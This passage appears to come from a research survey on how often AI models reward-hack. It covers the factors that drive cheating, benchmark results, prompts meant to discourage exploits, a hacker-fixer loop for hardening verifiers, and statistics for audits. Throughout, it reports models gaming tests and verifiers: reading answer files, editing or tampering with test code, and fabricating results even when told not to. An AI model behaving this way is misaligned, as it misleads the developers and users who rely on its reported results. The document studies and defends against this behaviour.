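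A cheating attempt can also fail. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. METR first looked for hacking among runs with unusually high scores, then read every run on the three families of tasks where it had found some. The full reading found far more attempts, because many had failed and so had not produced high scores. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were stored in the environment. METR counted this as reward hacking, since the behaviour could have come from hacking in training. In the formula, *u* was high and *a* was zero for this task.

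The o3 results also show that a model can understand the task and cheat anyway. The agent in the CoastRunners boat race lacked the general knowledge to work out what the game's designers wanted. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether a hack it had planned followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its hack was what the user wanted, so it may have hacked partly because it misread the task. Instructions to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, however, on one task that METR tested with several prompts.

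Inclination is easier to compare between models when the other two factors are constant, as they nearly are in several settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built. In one, a model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and a loose check will accept an invented answer in the right format. No model can do the missing task honestly, and inventing an answer takes little skill, so differences in the hack rate mostly reflect inclination. Across all eight of their settings, Grok 4 had the highest average hack rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

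The formula leaves out the common case where a model cheats on a task it could have solved. When Thaman removed the grader's index from the log task, o3 solved the task honestly. The other models' reasoning also often describes exploits as a way to save effort. One model wrote that checking a folder of metadata "would be much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified the exploit in 72% of their exploit runs.

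Thaman also tested a hardened version of the whole benchmark, with stricter output checks, randomised intermediate files, verification of each step and restricted file access. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Few of the exploits can therefore have been necessary for a correct result.

### Why difficulty depends on the model

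How much a model needs an exploit depends on how hard the task is for it. The hard variants of the Reward Hacking Benchmark have two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run is 23 on hard variants and 12 on standard ones. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0% on the standard tasks to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself, so the evidence is the increase across all 13 models.

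Thaman concludes that models cheat when an exploit is simpler than honest work, and argues that the hard variants leave the available exploits unchanged. But the hard variants also contain more decoy files, which the benchmark's file-access policy puts in the same category as cached answers and other material that an agent has no honest reason to read. Some of the rise in cheating might therefore come from the extra opportunities.

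Exploit rates also depend on whether a model can check its own work. In chains of linked tasks, exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader scores against data or limits hidden from the agent. Before that, the agent can check most of its results itself, for example by counting records. A weaker model may have to guess at a step that a stronger model can complete confidently, so the point at which cheating becomes attractive can vary between models.

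How strongly training reinforces an exploit also depends on the model. GRPO reinforces an exploit most when the rest of its group fails. The problems that Lyu and colleagues counted as hard were hard for their small model, and a stronger one would have solved many of them in most of its attempts, so the same exploit can be reinforced less in the stronger model's training. If the developer then moves the stronger model on to harder problems, it again becomes likely that an exploit will be the only success in its group.

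An audit can also miss a weak test because the attacker is too capable. Such a model may find the honest solution easiest to write, as when Rajan's stronger attacker offered correct fixes as exploits.

### Do more capable models hack more?

Experiments by Pan and colleagues in 2022 support the idea that capability makes hacking worse. They trained agents on hand-built, flawed proxy rewards, varying the size of the network, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

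Three years later METR reported that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its general suite of software tasks, and in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured their rates.

Pan and colleagues compared agents trained only on the flawed reward. Developers also train commercial language models to follow instructions and behave well, so a model's capability and its inclination to exploit flaws can vary separately. In Thaman's results, success and exploit rates were only weakly correlated across the 13 models (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had no exploits on standard ones. o3 came second, only 0.6 points behind on success, but had an exploit rate of 11.8%. R1-Zero had the most exploits and came tenth in success.

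Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest the same for newer models. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model must find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system within stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's pass rates on expert-level tasks for four of those models.

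| Model | Expert-level tasks passed (%) | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 11.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6 | 9.1 |

At each company, the model that passed more expert-level tasks cheated less often. This pattern does not hold across companies, since GPT-5.5 cheated more often than the much weaker Opus 4.7. The reason is unclear because the table covers only four models and has no common measure of need, but the results contradict the claim that more capable models always hack more.

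AISI notes that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding it. It reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no cheating that went uncaught in its published capability results, but a lower detected rate in a stronger model could still mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort also has mixed effects. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high effort, and all six had higher average exploit rates at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models in this test had exploit rates at least as high with no reasoning as at high effort.

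### What comparisons between models leave open

A difference in hack rates between two models rarely shows what caused it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the hacking came from training that had rewarded exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

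EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. When it instead fine-tuned models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models picked up a general tendency to hack much more readily than the Qwen 3 models. The reason for this difference may lie anywhere in the models' earlier training.

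The *scaffold*, the software that passes a model's tool calls to the environment and returns the results, can also affect the rate of reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Each model ran in its own native scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex. According to the paper, the scaffold is not expected to affect a model's inclination to hack, but it may affect the quality of the model's work. A model that works less well in its scaffold may need a shortcut more.

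Thaman avoided this by running all models in the same simple loop, but conditions still differed slightly. OpenAI's reasoning models used their default sampling settings while the others ran at a fixed temperature, and the 15-minute limit was more restrictive for slower models. In one R1-Zero run that ended in fabricated results, the model's reasoning included a mention of time constraints.

Finally, the number of exploits found depends on the detection method. METR compared its two methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model. Searching for suspiciously high scores found three cases of hacking and a language model reading the transcripts found four, but only two cases were found by both methods. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks on programming problems: hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files.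 They found that the judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little.

Ambiguous cases matter most when exploit rates are close to zero. Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With a sample of 50, though, the rules could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. That is higher than the exploit rate of eight of the 13 models on standard tasks.

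## Prompts, hints and sight of the verifier

Changing the instructions can alter a hack rate as much as changing the model. In one experiment described below, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of a set of coding tasks under one prompt and on 1% of the same tasks under another. Prompts range from an explicit ban on cheating to an instruction to cheat accompanied by the verifier's code, and what a hack rate measures depends on where the prompt falls in that range.

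| What the model gets | What its hack rate estimates |
|---|---|
| A ban on hacking | How often it exploits the verifier anyway, whether on purpose, by accident or through misunderstanding |
| No mention of hacking | Spontaneous hacking, in which ability, inclination and need all play a part |
| Permission to use shortcuts | Hacking once the conflict with the user's wishes has gone |
| An instruction to hack | Mostly ability, provided that the model obeys |
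| An instruction to hack, with a hint | Ability to carry out an exploit that someone else found |
| An instruction to hack, with the verifier's code | Ability to find flaws when nothing about the scoring is secret |

These steps change different factors in the formula p = (1 − s) × u × a, where *s* is the probability of an honest solution, *u* the probability that a stuck model tries to cheat, and *a* the probability that cheating works. A ban on cheating lowers *u*. An instruction to hack raises *u* and also leads the model to cheat without getting stuck first, so an obedient model's hack rate is close to *a*. Hints and sight of the verifier's code raise *a*.

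It is unclear whether a shortcut that the user allows should count as an exploit. By allowing it, the user has changed the task, so a model that takes it goes against nobody's intent. But the verifier still rewards work that the model did not do, and a gold check written for the original task would count the shortcut as an exploit.

### Prompts that discourage hacking

Prompts are easiest to compare on tasks that have no honest solution, because every model must then cheat to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, by having a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A submission can pass only by violating the specification,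 so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

The four prompts compared on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks all forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Those two instructions contradict each other on these tasks, so a model that passes might only be resolving the contradiction. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks under both this prompt and the second, which left out the demand to pass. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to fit the test. It cut the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores.

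Prompt wording mattered much less on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Moving from a looser prompt to a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Some of this cheating seems to happen because the agents have no acceptable way to stop. They normally had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An environment that rewards only a passing patch lacks this option, because a model that correctly reports a broken task scores zero.

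Anthropic publishes pairs of rates for its own models in system cards, which accompany a release and describe how the company tested the model. The table gives figures from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the card. The tasks are again impossible. Some involve code, and others require the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface.

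| Model | Coding, no added prompt (%) | Coding, anti-hacking prompt (%) | Graphical interface, neutral prompt (%) | Graphical interface, anti-hacking prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 |

On coding tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is 7.5 points without the anti-hacking prompt and 17.5 points with it, so the comparison between the two models depends on the prompt. On the graphical tasks, Opus 4.6 had a higher hacking rate with the anti-hacking prompt than without it. That could be chance if the number of runs was small, but it suggests that a ban may not always lower the rate.

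Forbidding a model to cheat can also fail during training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO for 500 steps on hard programming problems. The system prompt described three known ways to cheat the testing software, and its framing varied in five steps from asking the model to use them to forbidding it. The reward depended on the exploitable tests, and a stricter evaluator outside the testing software served as a gold check. In all four models, the pass rate on the exploitable tests rose while the pass rate on the gold check stayed near zero. Bans delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

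Because the bans described the forbidden methods, they were also hints. They led one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to describe its own use of the three methods as a way of preventing reward hacking, even though it could still identify them as reward hacks.

### Rules, pressure and memory in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants loopholes in a collection of text games to create a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The agent plays a game such as Wordle, where it must guess a hidden word, and can also browse a small simulated file system. One file contains the solution, and another contains the game's source code with a deliberate bug. Reading the solution or exploiting the bug counts as a hack.

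The researchers varied the prompt in two ways for five models on three games, with ten runs for each combination. In the first comparison, the prompt told the agent to win, to win within the rules, or to win without any hacks or unintended behaviour. Hack rates fell with each stricter prompt for all five models, but hacking still occurred under the explicit ban. The second comparison began with the same plain instruction to win and added pressure. A stronger prompt promised rewards and punishments, and the strongest told the agent that it would be replaced if it failed. Pressure made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when it was higher, which the researchers have no explanation for.

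The benchmark counts opening the solution file as a hack, even though the plain prompt does not say which files the agent may read. Some of the drop in hacking under the stricter prompts may therefore come from clearer rules rather than greater restraint. The researchers note that an agent might open a file out of curiosity. They also quote reasoning in which models state a game's rules and then decide to break them.

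In a separate test, they made the games harder, for example by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two or raising the number of Tower of Hanoi disks from three to seven. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games, in line with Thaman's results on hard variants.

*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks that were easier in their original form. The formula may explain the difference. In the text games, a harder puzzle lowers *s*, so the agent needs the hack more. In the impossible tasks, *s* is zero whatever the original difficulty, and a more complex codebase mainly lowers *a*. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini similarly suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut.

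Memory of earlier games can also increase hacking. In Wordle runs of ten consecutive games, in which the agent remembered the earlier ones, three of the five models often played several games before they found the solution file. After a model had used the file once, it almost always used it again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but much of the effect may have a simpler explanation: an agent that remembers where the file is no longer has to find it, so its memory works as a hint. In either case the games are not independent, and a hack rate measured on single games will understate hacking in long sessions.

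Feedback has a similar but milder effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models submit several times and see test results in between raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Hints and worked examples

A hint can help show whether a model that doesn't cheat is unwilling to or hasn't noticed that it could. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes a version of Wordle with six levels of concealment for the solution file, tested with 30 runs per model at each level. At the lowest level, the prompt gives the file's location, and Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run. At the next level, the file is in the agent's starting folder, where a single command would list it, but neither model read it at that level or any higher one. An auditor who used only the higher levels would have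 measured a hack rate of zero for both models and might have concluded that they were unwilling to cheat.

Examples can also serve as hints. Hu and colleagues gave coding models three, five or ten programs to use as references for a new task. The programs came from another agent that had learned to hack in training, and all of them had passed the exploitable tests, many by cheating. The table gives the percentage of the models' new programs that were confirmed hacks when the other agent's main trick was a configuration file that changes how test results are reported.

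| Model | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The kind of exploit in the examples also mattered. When the references came from an agent that mostly ended the test run early, Opus 4.7's rate with ten references was 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, which another programmer might copy in good faith, whereas a command to stop the program has no obvious connection to the task.

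In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 cheated slightly more often than Opus 4.7. In a different test, where the models were shown ten dishonest examples, Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in almost none. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that elicitation can change which model hacks more often, as well as raise every model's rate.

Even after training, a hint's effect can disappear when the hint is removed. *Inoculation prompting* adds a sentence that encourages or excuses a bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model ties the behaviour to that sentence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with a sentence hinting at a loophole exploited it almost every time when the sentence was in the prompt, and almost never when it was removed. EleutherAI has described training runs in which models hacked only when prompted.

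### Models told to hack: Terminal Wrench

In the audit that found 16% of terminal tasks hackable, the models were told to hack but were not shown the verifier's code. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues released the data in *Terminal Wrench* (April 2026). The tasks came from five public benchmarks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server or repair a script.

The first stage of the audit took 1,860 tasks and added to their instructions a request to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. Several models and several versions of the request produced over 40,000 trials, about 22 per task. A language model sorted the results into serious exploits, lesser hacks, honest solutions and failures. At least one hack turned up in 395 tasks. The second stage attacked those 395 tasks again with a more robust procedure and further trials. Automated classification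 and some checks by hand confirmed that 331 of them were hackable.

The table covers the second-stage attempts on the confirmed tasks. The percentages are shares of each model's attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Hacks | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 (45%) | 1,027 (42%) | 316 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 (69%) | 38 (2%) | 630 (29%) |
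| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 (61%) | 151 (9%) | 495 (30%) |

These rates are weak evidence about terminal tasks in general, because the dataset includes only tasks that some model had already hacked. The differences between models are more informative. All three had instructions to hack, but Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Opus may have been less willing to cheat, or it may have found the honest solution easier. The counts are consistent with either explanation, but they show that an instruction to hack does not raise every model's *u* to 1. An audit that used only Opus would have used many of its attempts on honest solutions.

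Zhong and colleagues used the same data in their paper on hardening later in 2026, but reported 323 hackable tasks, or 16%, instead of 331. The percentage fell mostly because they removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total. The five benchmarks contain 1,968 tasks, but 108 of these appear in two benchmarks, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. The 331 tasks are 17.8% of the distinct tasks. The 323 tasks are 16.4% of 1,968 and 17.4% of 1,860.

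They don't explain why the other eight tasks are missing. Three came from SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, and five came from the other four. Both papers report 3,632 recorded hacks, so someone may have merged duplicate tasks instead of deleting any, but this is a guess.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues use elicited attacks to repair verifiers. Three language-model agents take turns. The *hacker* tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, the *fixer* changes the verifier to reject what the hacker did, and the *solver* does the task honestly to make sure that the changed verifier still accepts real solutions. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four tries at the original task, and tasks that it cannot solve are left out. Each iteration then has three phases:

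1. **Attack.** The hacker gets the task and an instruction to earn the full reward by a shortcut. It has up to three tries, and in later tries it sees summaries of the earlier failures.
2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, and edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. If it judges that the hacker actually solved the task, it can say so and leave the verifier unchanged.
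3. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task once against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If it fails, the edit is discarded, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop stops when all three attacks in an iteration fail, and the task then counts as "robust against the current hacker". It also stops if the fixer judges three hacks in a row to be honest solutions, or after ten iterations.

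Two additions widen the search. The hacker can read the verifier's code for the first eight iterations, and must then work without seeing it, as a policy in training would. Fixers working on different tasks can share general repairs in a common store, which helps when many tasks use the same testing software.

In the first trial, Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer on 100 KernelBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues then tested the resulting verifier on one of them, matrix multiplication, with attacks by two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither saw the verifier's code. Some prompts included a hint describing one of 15 publicly reported exploits, and others only told the model to get the highest score by any means. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

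| How the verifier was hardened | Gemini, with hint | Gemini, no hint | Opus, with hint | Opus, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 62 | 76 | 44 | 61 |
| Blind hacker, no shared repairs | 52 | 20 | 44 | 61 |
| Blind hacker, shared repairs | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Hacker sees the code, no shared repairs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacker sees the code, shared repairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that a task can be "robust against the current hacker" and still be hackable by another model. A blind Gemini 3 Flash found no more exploits after two iterations, so the loop marked the task as robust. Without a hint, Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, as often as on the original verifier.

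The two zeros for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last row rest on 133 attacks with hints and 49 without. They also depend on a later correction to the verifier. The solver in this trial was a fixed reference solution that never used the standard method of submitting custom code shown in the task instructions, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. In the eleventh iteration the fixer tested a solution that used the standard method, saw it fail and narrowed the block, but in the last two iterations it copied the broad version back from the common store. The final verifier rejected every honest solution as well as every attack. Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax the two checks responsible. The relaxed verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks. Relaxing the verifier from the fifth iteration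 in the same way raised the success rate of Gemini's hinted attacks from 5% to 41%, so the earlier low rate was partly due to excessive strictness.

The second trial covered 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles. Hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 50% of the time before hardening and 39% after. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The eight hints described weaknesses that human researchers had found, all of which involve tampering with programs that the verifier relies on. Such tampering is harder to defend against because the verifier in these tasks runs in the same container where the agent has been working. Before hardening, success rates ranged from 17% to 87% depending on the hint.

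Hardening also lowered the share of ordinary attempts that passed from 76% to 65%, because some new checks rejected honest solutions that didn't solve the task in a particular way.

### What a weaker attacker can defend against

Zhong and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong* hardening: a weaker model that can read the verifier's code builds defences that hold against a stronger model that cannot. Reading the code makes up for the difference in ability because the hacker can target particular checks instead of guessing. For example, hackers with the code twice found the KernelBench exploit that slows down the reference solution, while 49 attempts without the code missed it. The exploit did not strictly require the code, since the instructions already explain that the score is a ratio of two running times.

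The KernelBench results strongly support the claim, but only for a narrow case. All 100 tasks use the same verifier, so a repair made for one task protects the others. The final verifier for matrix multiplication, for example, contains defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench is closer to the usual case because each task has its own tests. There, a blind Gemini 3.1 Pro with three attempts per task could still pass 30% of the hardened verifiers.

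Seeing the code mattered there as well. When the loop's hacker worked without seeing it but shared repairs, attacks without hints became much rarer, but hinted attacks became slightly more common than before hardening. With honest solutions excluded by a language model, the rise was from 43% to 51%. The blind hacker never tried the kinds of tampering described in the hints, so the fixers did not defend against them, and the testing code they added may have created more to exploit.

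The claim also concerns a stronger attacker that gets no feedback. Zhong and colleagues collected attacks on KernelBench once and scored them against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is equivalent to attacking each version afresh, because a blind attacker's submissions cannot depend on code it never sees. That is right for a fixed model, but not for a policy in training, which gets a reward from the hardened verifier at every step and changes in response. The experiments don't test whether the defences hold in that case.

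Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can find only the exploits its hacker can find. They argue that this matters less when the hacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, because models trained on similar data tend to think of similar exploits. They recommend replacing the hacker as models improve.

Hardening cannot fix every task, either. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

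### Whether an elicited rate is an upper bound

If a model hacks successfully 30% of the time when it is trying to, it seems natural that it would hack no more than 30% of the time when it isn't. The elicited rate would then give a developer a safe upper bound on spontaneous hacking.

In the Terminal Bench trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked far more often when told to than in ordinary attempts. Under that instruction, it produced judge-confirmed hacks in 31.5% of its attempts at the original tasks. It also made three ordinary attempts at each task, and the judge flagged only five of the passing ones as illegitimate. A manual check found that one of these was a false alarm and the other four were borderline.

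However, a model's hack rate when told to hack is not guaranteed to be an upper limit on its spontaneous hack rate. A model can decline an instruction to hack, as Opus 4.6 may have done in many of its 1,027 honest solutions, and still take shortcuts when it is stuck and nobody has mentioned hacking. The instruction also changes which exploits a model tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier accepts both tampering with its files and a careless half-finished fix. Without the instruction, a model never tampers but submits the half-finished fix in 10% of attempts. Told to hack, it tampers successfully in 5% of attempts and submits the half-finished fix in 1%. Its elicited hack rate is then 6%, below its spontaneous rate of 10%.

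More information can also lower the rate. On the original KernelBench verifier, Gemini's rate was 14 points lower with a hint than without one, and Opus's was 17 points lower. Each hint pointed to one exploit, and some of the 15 exploits rely on features that matrix multiplication lacks, such as a loss function. An attacker without a hint could pick any exploit that worked.

An audit's result is not even a ceiling for other audits. The same 77 Terminal Bench tasks have at least three different percentages, all from models with instructions to hack and no sight of the code:

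| Test on the original 77 tasks | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| The *Terminal Wrench* audit, three models | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three attempts per task, no hint | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight hints, three runs of each | 100% |

The last two rows count only hacks that a language-model judge confirmed. The audit made more attempts per task than the second test but found fewer hackable tasks, perhaps because the prompts and the confirmation process differed. With the hints, every task was hacked at least once.

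For the same model, tasks and number of attempts, the elicited hacking rate is therefore likely to exceed the spontaneous one. A different model, or the same model after further training, may still exceed that elicited rate. A low elicited rate from a few attempts is also weak evidence about a run that makes thousands.

### Whether elicited exploits are artificial

Another objection is that elicited exploits are artificial. Developers do not normally tell a policy to cheat during training or show it the verifier's code. If a loophole appears only under those conditions, the policy may never try it, and repairs could rule out honest solutions for no benefit. The Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* stopped hacking when the hint was removed, which gives the objection some support. So do the eight Terminal Bench hints, which Zhong and colleagues say agents have not used in the wild. On this reasoning,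 the 17% success rate without hints is a better guide to the hardened tasks in training than the 39% rate with them.

Zhong and colleagues tried to limit the problem through the hacker's instructions. They told a hacker that could read the verifier's code not to use an exploit that an attacker without the code would have almost no chance of finding, such as overwriting an internal variable by name. The instruction relies on the hacker to judge what others could discover.

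The KernelBench exploits are harder to dismiss, because several of the 15 hints come from reports on systems trained with reinforcement learning. According to Zhong and colleagues, one of these reports records a method of hiding work from the timer in 82 of 250 runs. They also sampled ten results from the public archive of another system, CUDA Agent, and at least nine fit a pattern in which the submission changes a shared setting and puts the reference solution at a disadvantage. Some of these submissions are arguably legitimate, and Zhong and colleagues set their threshold for a successful attack high enough to exclude them. Even so, the pattern resembles an exploit on another task that slowed down the reference and that 49 blind attempts had missed.

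A policy can also get information from its earlier training that an auditor would otherwise supply in a prompt. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues removed all mention of hacking from the system prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the same four models on synthetic documents containing the kind of facts about the testing software that a coding model might find in ordinary documentation. All four learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

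## Time to first exploit for a fixed model

An auditor can get a different result with the same model and prompt by making more attempts. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task it could pass only by editing a checklist to make research it had not done look finished. The model did this in about 0.2% of independent attempts. At that rate, an auditor would probably have missed the exploit in ten attempts but seen it repeatedly in several thousand.

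### The chance of an exploit and the mean wait

If n attempts are independent and the hack rate is p, none of them is an exploit with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one exploit is therefore, as before,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At GPT-4o's rate of 0.2%, this comes to about 18% after 100 attempts and 86.5% after 1,000.

At a hack rate of p, the mean number of attempts up to and including the first exploit, M, is 1/p. The auditor always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it is not an exploit, and the auditor then needs M more attempts on average. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. At a hack rate of 0.2%, the mean is 500 attempts.

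The mean number of attempts to the first exploit is a poor guide to how many an audit needs. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of producing an exploit, the mean is 500 attempts, but an audit of that length still has a 37% chance of finding none. Half of all audits would find one within 347 attempts, and an audit needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

### What to count

*Time to first exploit* is the number of attempts that a fixed policy makes at an environment, under fixed elicitation, up to and including the first exploit that a gold check confirms. An auditor can express it in another unit, such as dollars, by adding up what all those attempts used, including the failed ones. If an attempt costs c dollars on average and the hack rate is p, the first exploit costs c/p on average. Thaman's benchmark runs cost between $5 and $50 each, so at a hack rate of 0.2% the first exploit would cost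 between $2,500 and $25,000 on average.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Gives p directly, and training also consumes attempts | A two-minute attempt counts as much as a two-hour one |
| Output tokens | Allows for attempts of different lengths | Models divide text into tokens differently |
| Tool calls | Locates the exploit within an attempt | Ignores the reasoning between calls |
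| Money | Matches the limit on most audits | Prices change and differ between companies |
| Hours | Tells a developer how long to wait | Depends on hardware and on how many attempts run at once |

Money is the best unit for an audit, because the auditor has a budget and wants to know what it will buy. The audit should also report the number of attempts, which remains meaningful when prices change. Attempts are the better unit for comparing models, provided that all models have the same limits on each attempt. If one model's attempts are much longer than another's, output tokens are fairer. McKee-Reid and colleagues used output tokens to compare a method that makes one attempt at a time with one that makes up to five in a row. They chose this unit because developers can often reuse stored input tokens at a much lower price.

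Costs and times are also hard to interpret without knowing the model and the procedure. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power for AI training, says anyone can reproduce reward hacking at the billion-parameter scale in under 30 minutes for less than $1. Those figures are for training a small model, and a single attempt at a long task by a fixed frontier model can cost more than that entire training run.

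The length of each run also affects the measured time to first exploit. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded agent runs. The median first try at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%, because the agents did legitimate work first. An auditor who stopped every run halfway to save money would miss most of these exploits and would therefore measure a longer time to first exploit.

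### When testing finds nothing

Suppose that an auditor makes 300 attempts and sees no exploit. The time to first exploit is then unknown, except that it is more than 300. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The auditor cannot conclude that p is zero, but can rule out large values. The largest hack rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which all 300 attempts would come up clean only 5% of the time:

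(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.99%. For other numbers of clean attempts, dividing 3 by the number gives a close approximation, as long as the number is not very small.

| Attempts without an exploit | Highest hack rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The second row roughly describes most tasks in the audit behind *Terminal Wrench*. The audit's first stage made about 22 attempts per task and found no hack in 1,465 of 1,860 tasks. For each of those 1,465 tasks, the result is compatible with a hack rate of up to 13%, averaged over the audit's models and prompts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* appears to describe the same audit and reports 409 tasks (22%) with a confirmed exploit, more than the other papers report. Even by that count, 78% of the tasks have only a censored result.

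The bound is also loose for a run as long as a training run. At a constant hack rate of 1%, a run of 59,000 attempts would contain about 590 exploits. To show with 95% confidence that such a run would contain fewer than one exploit on average, an auditor would need about 177,000 attempts without an exploit, three times as many as in the run.

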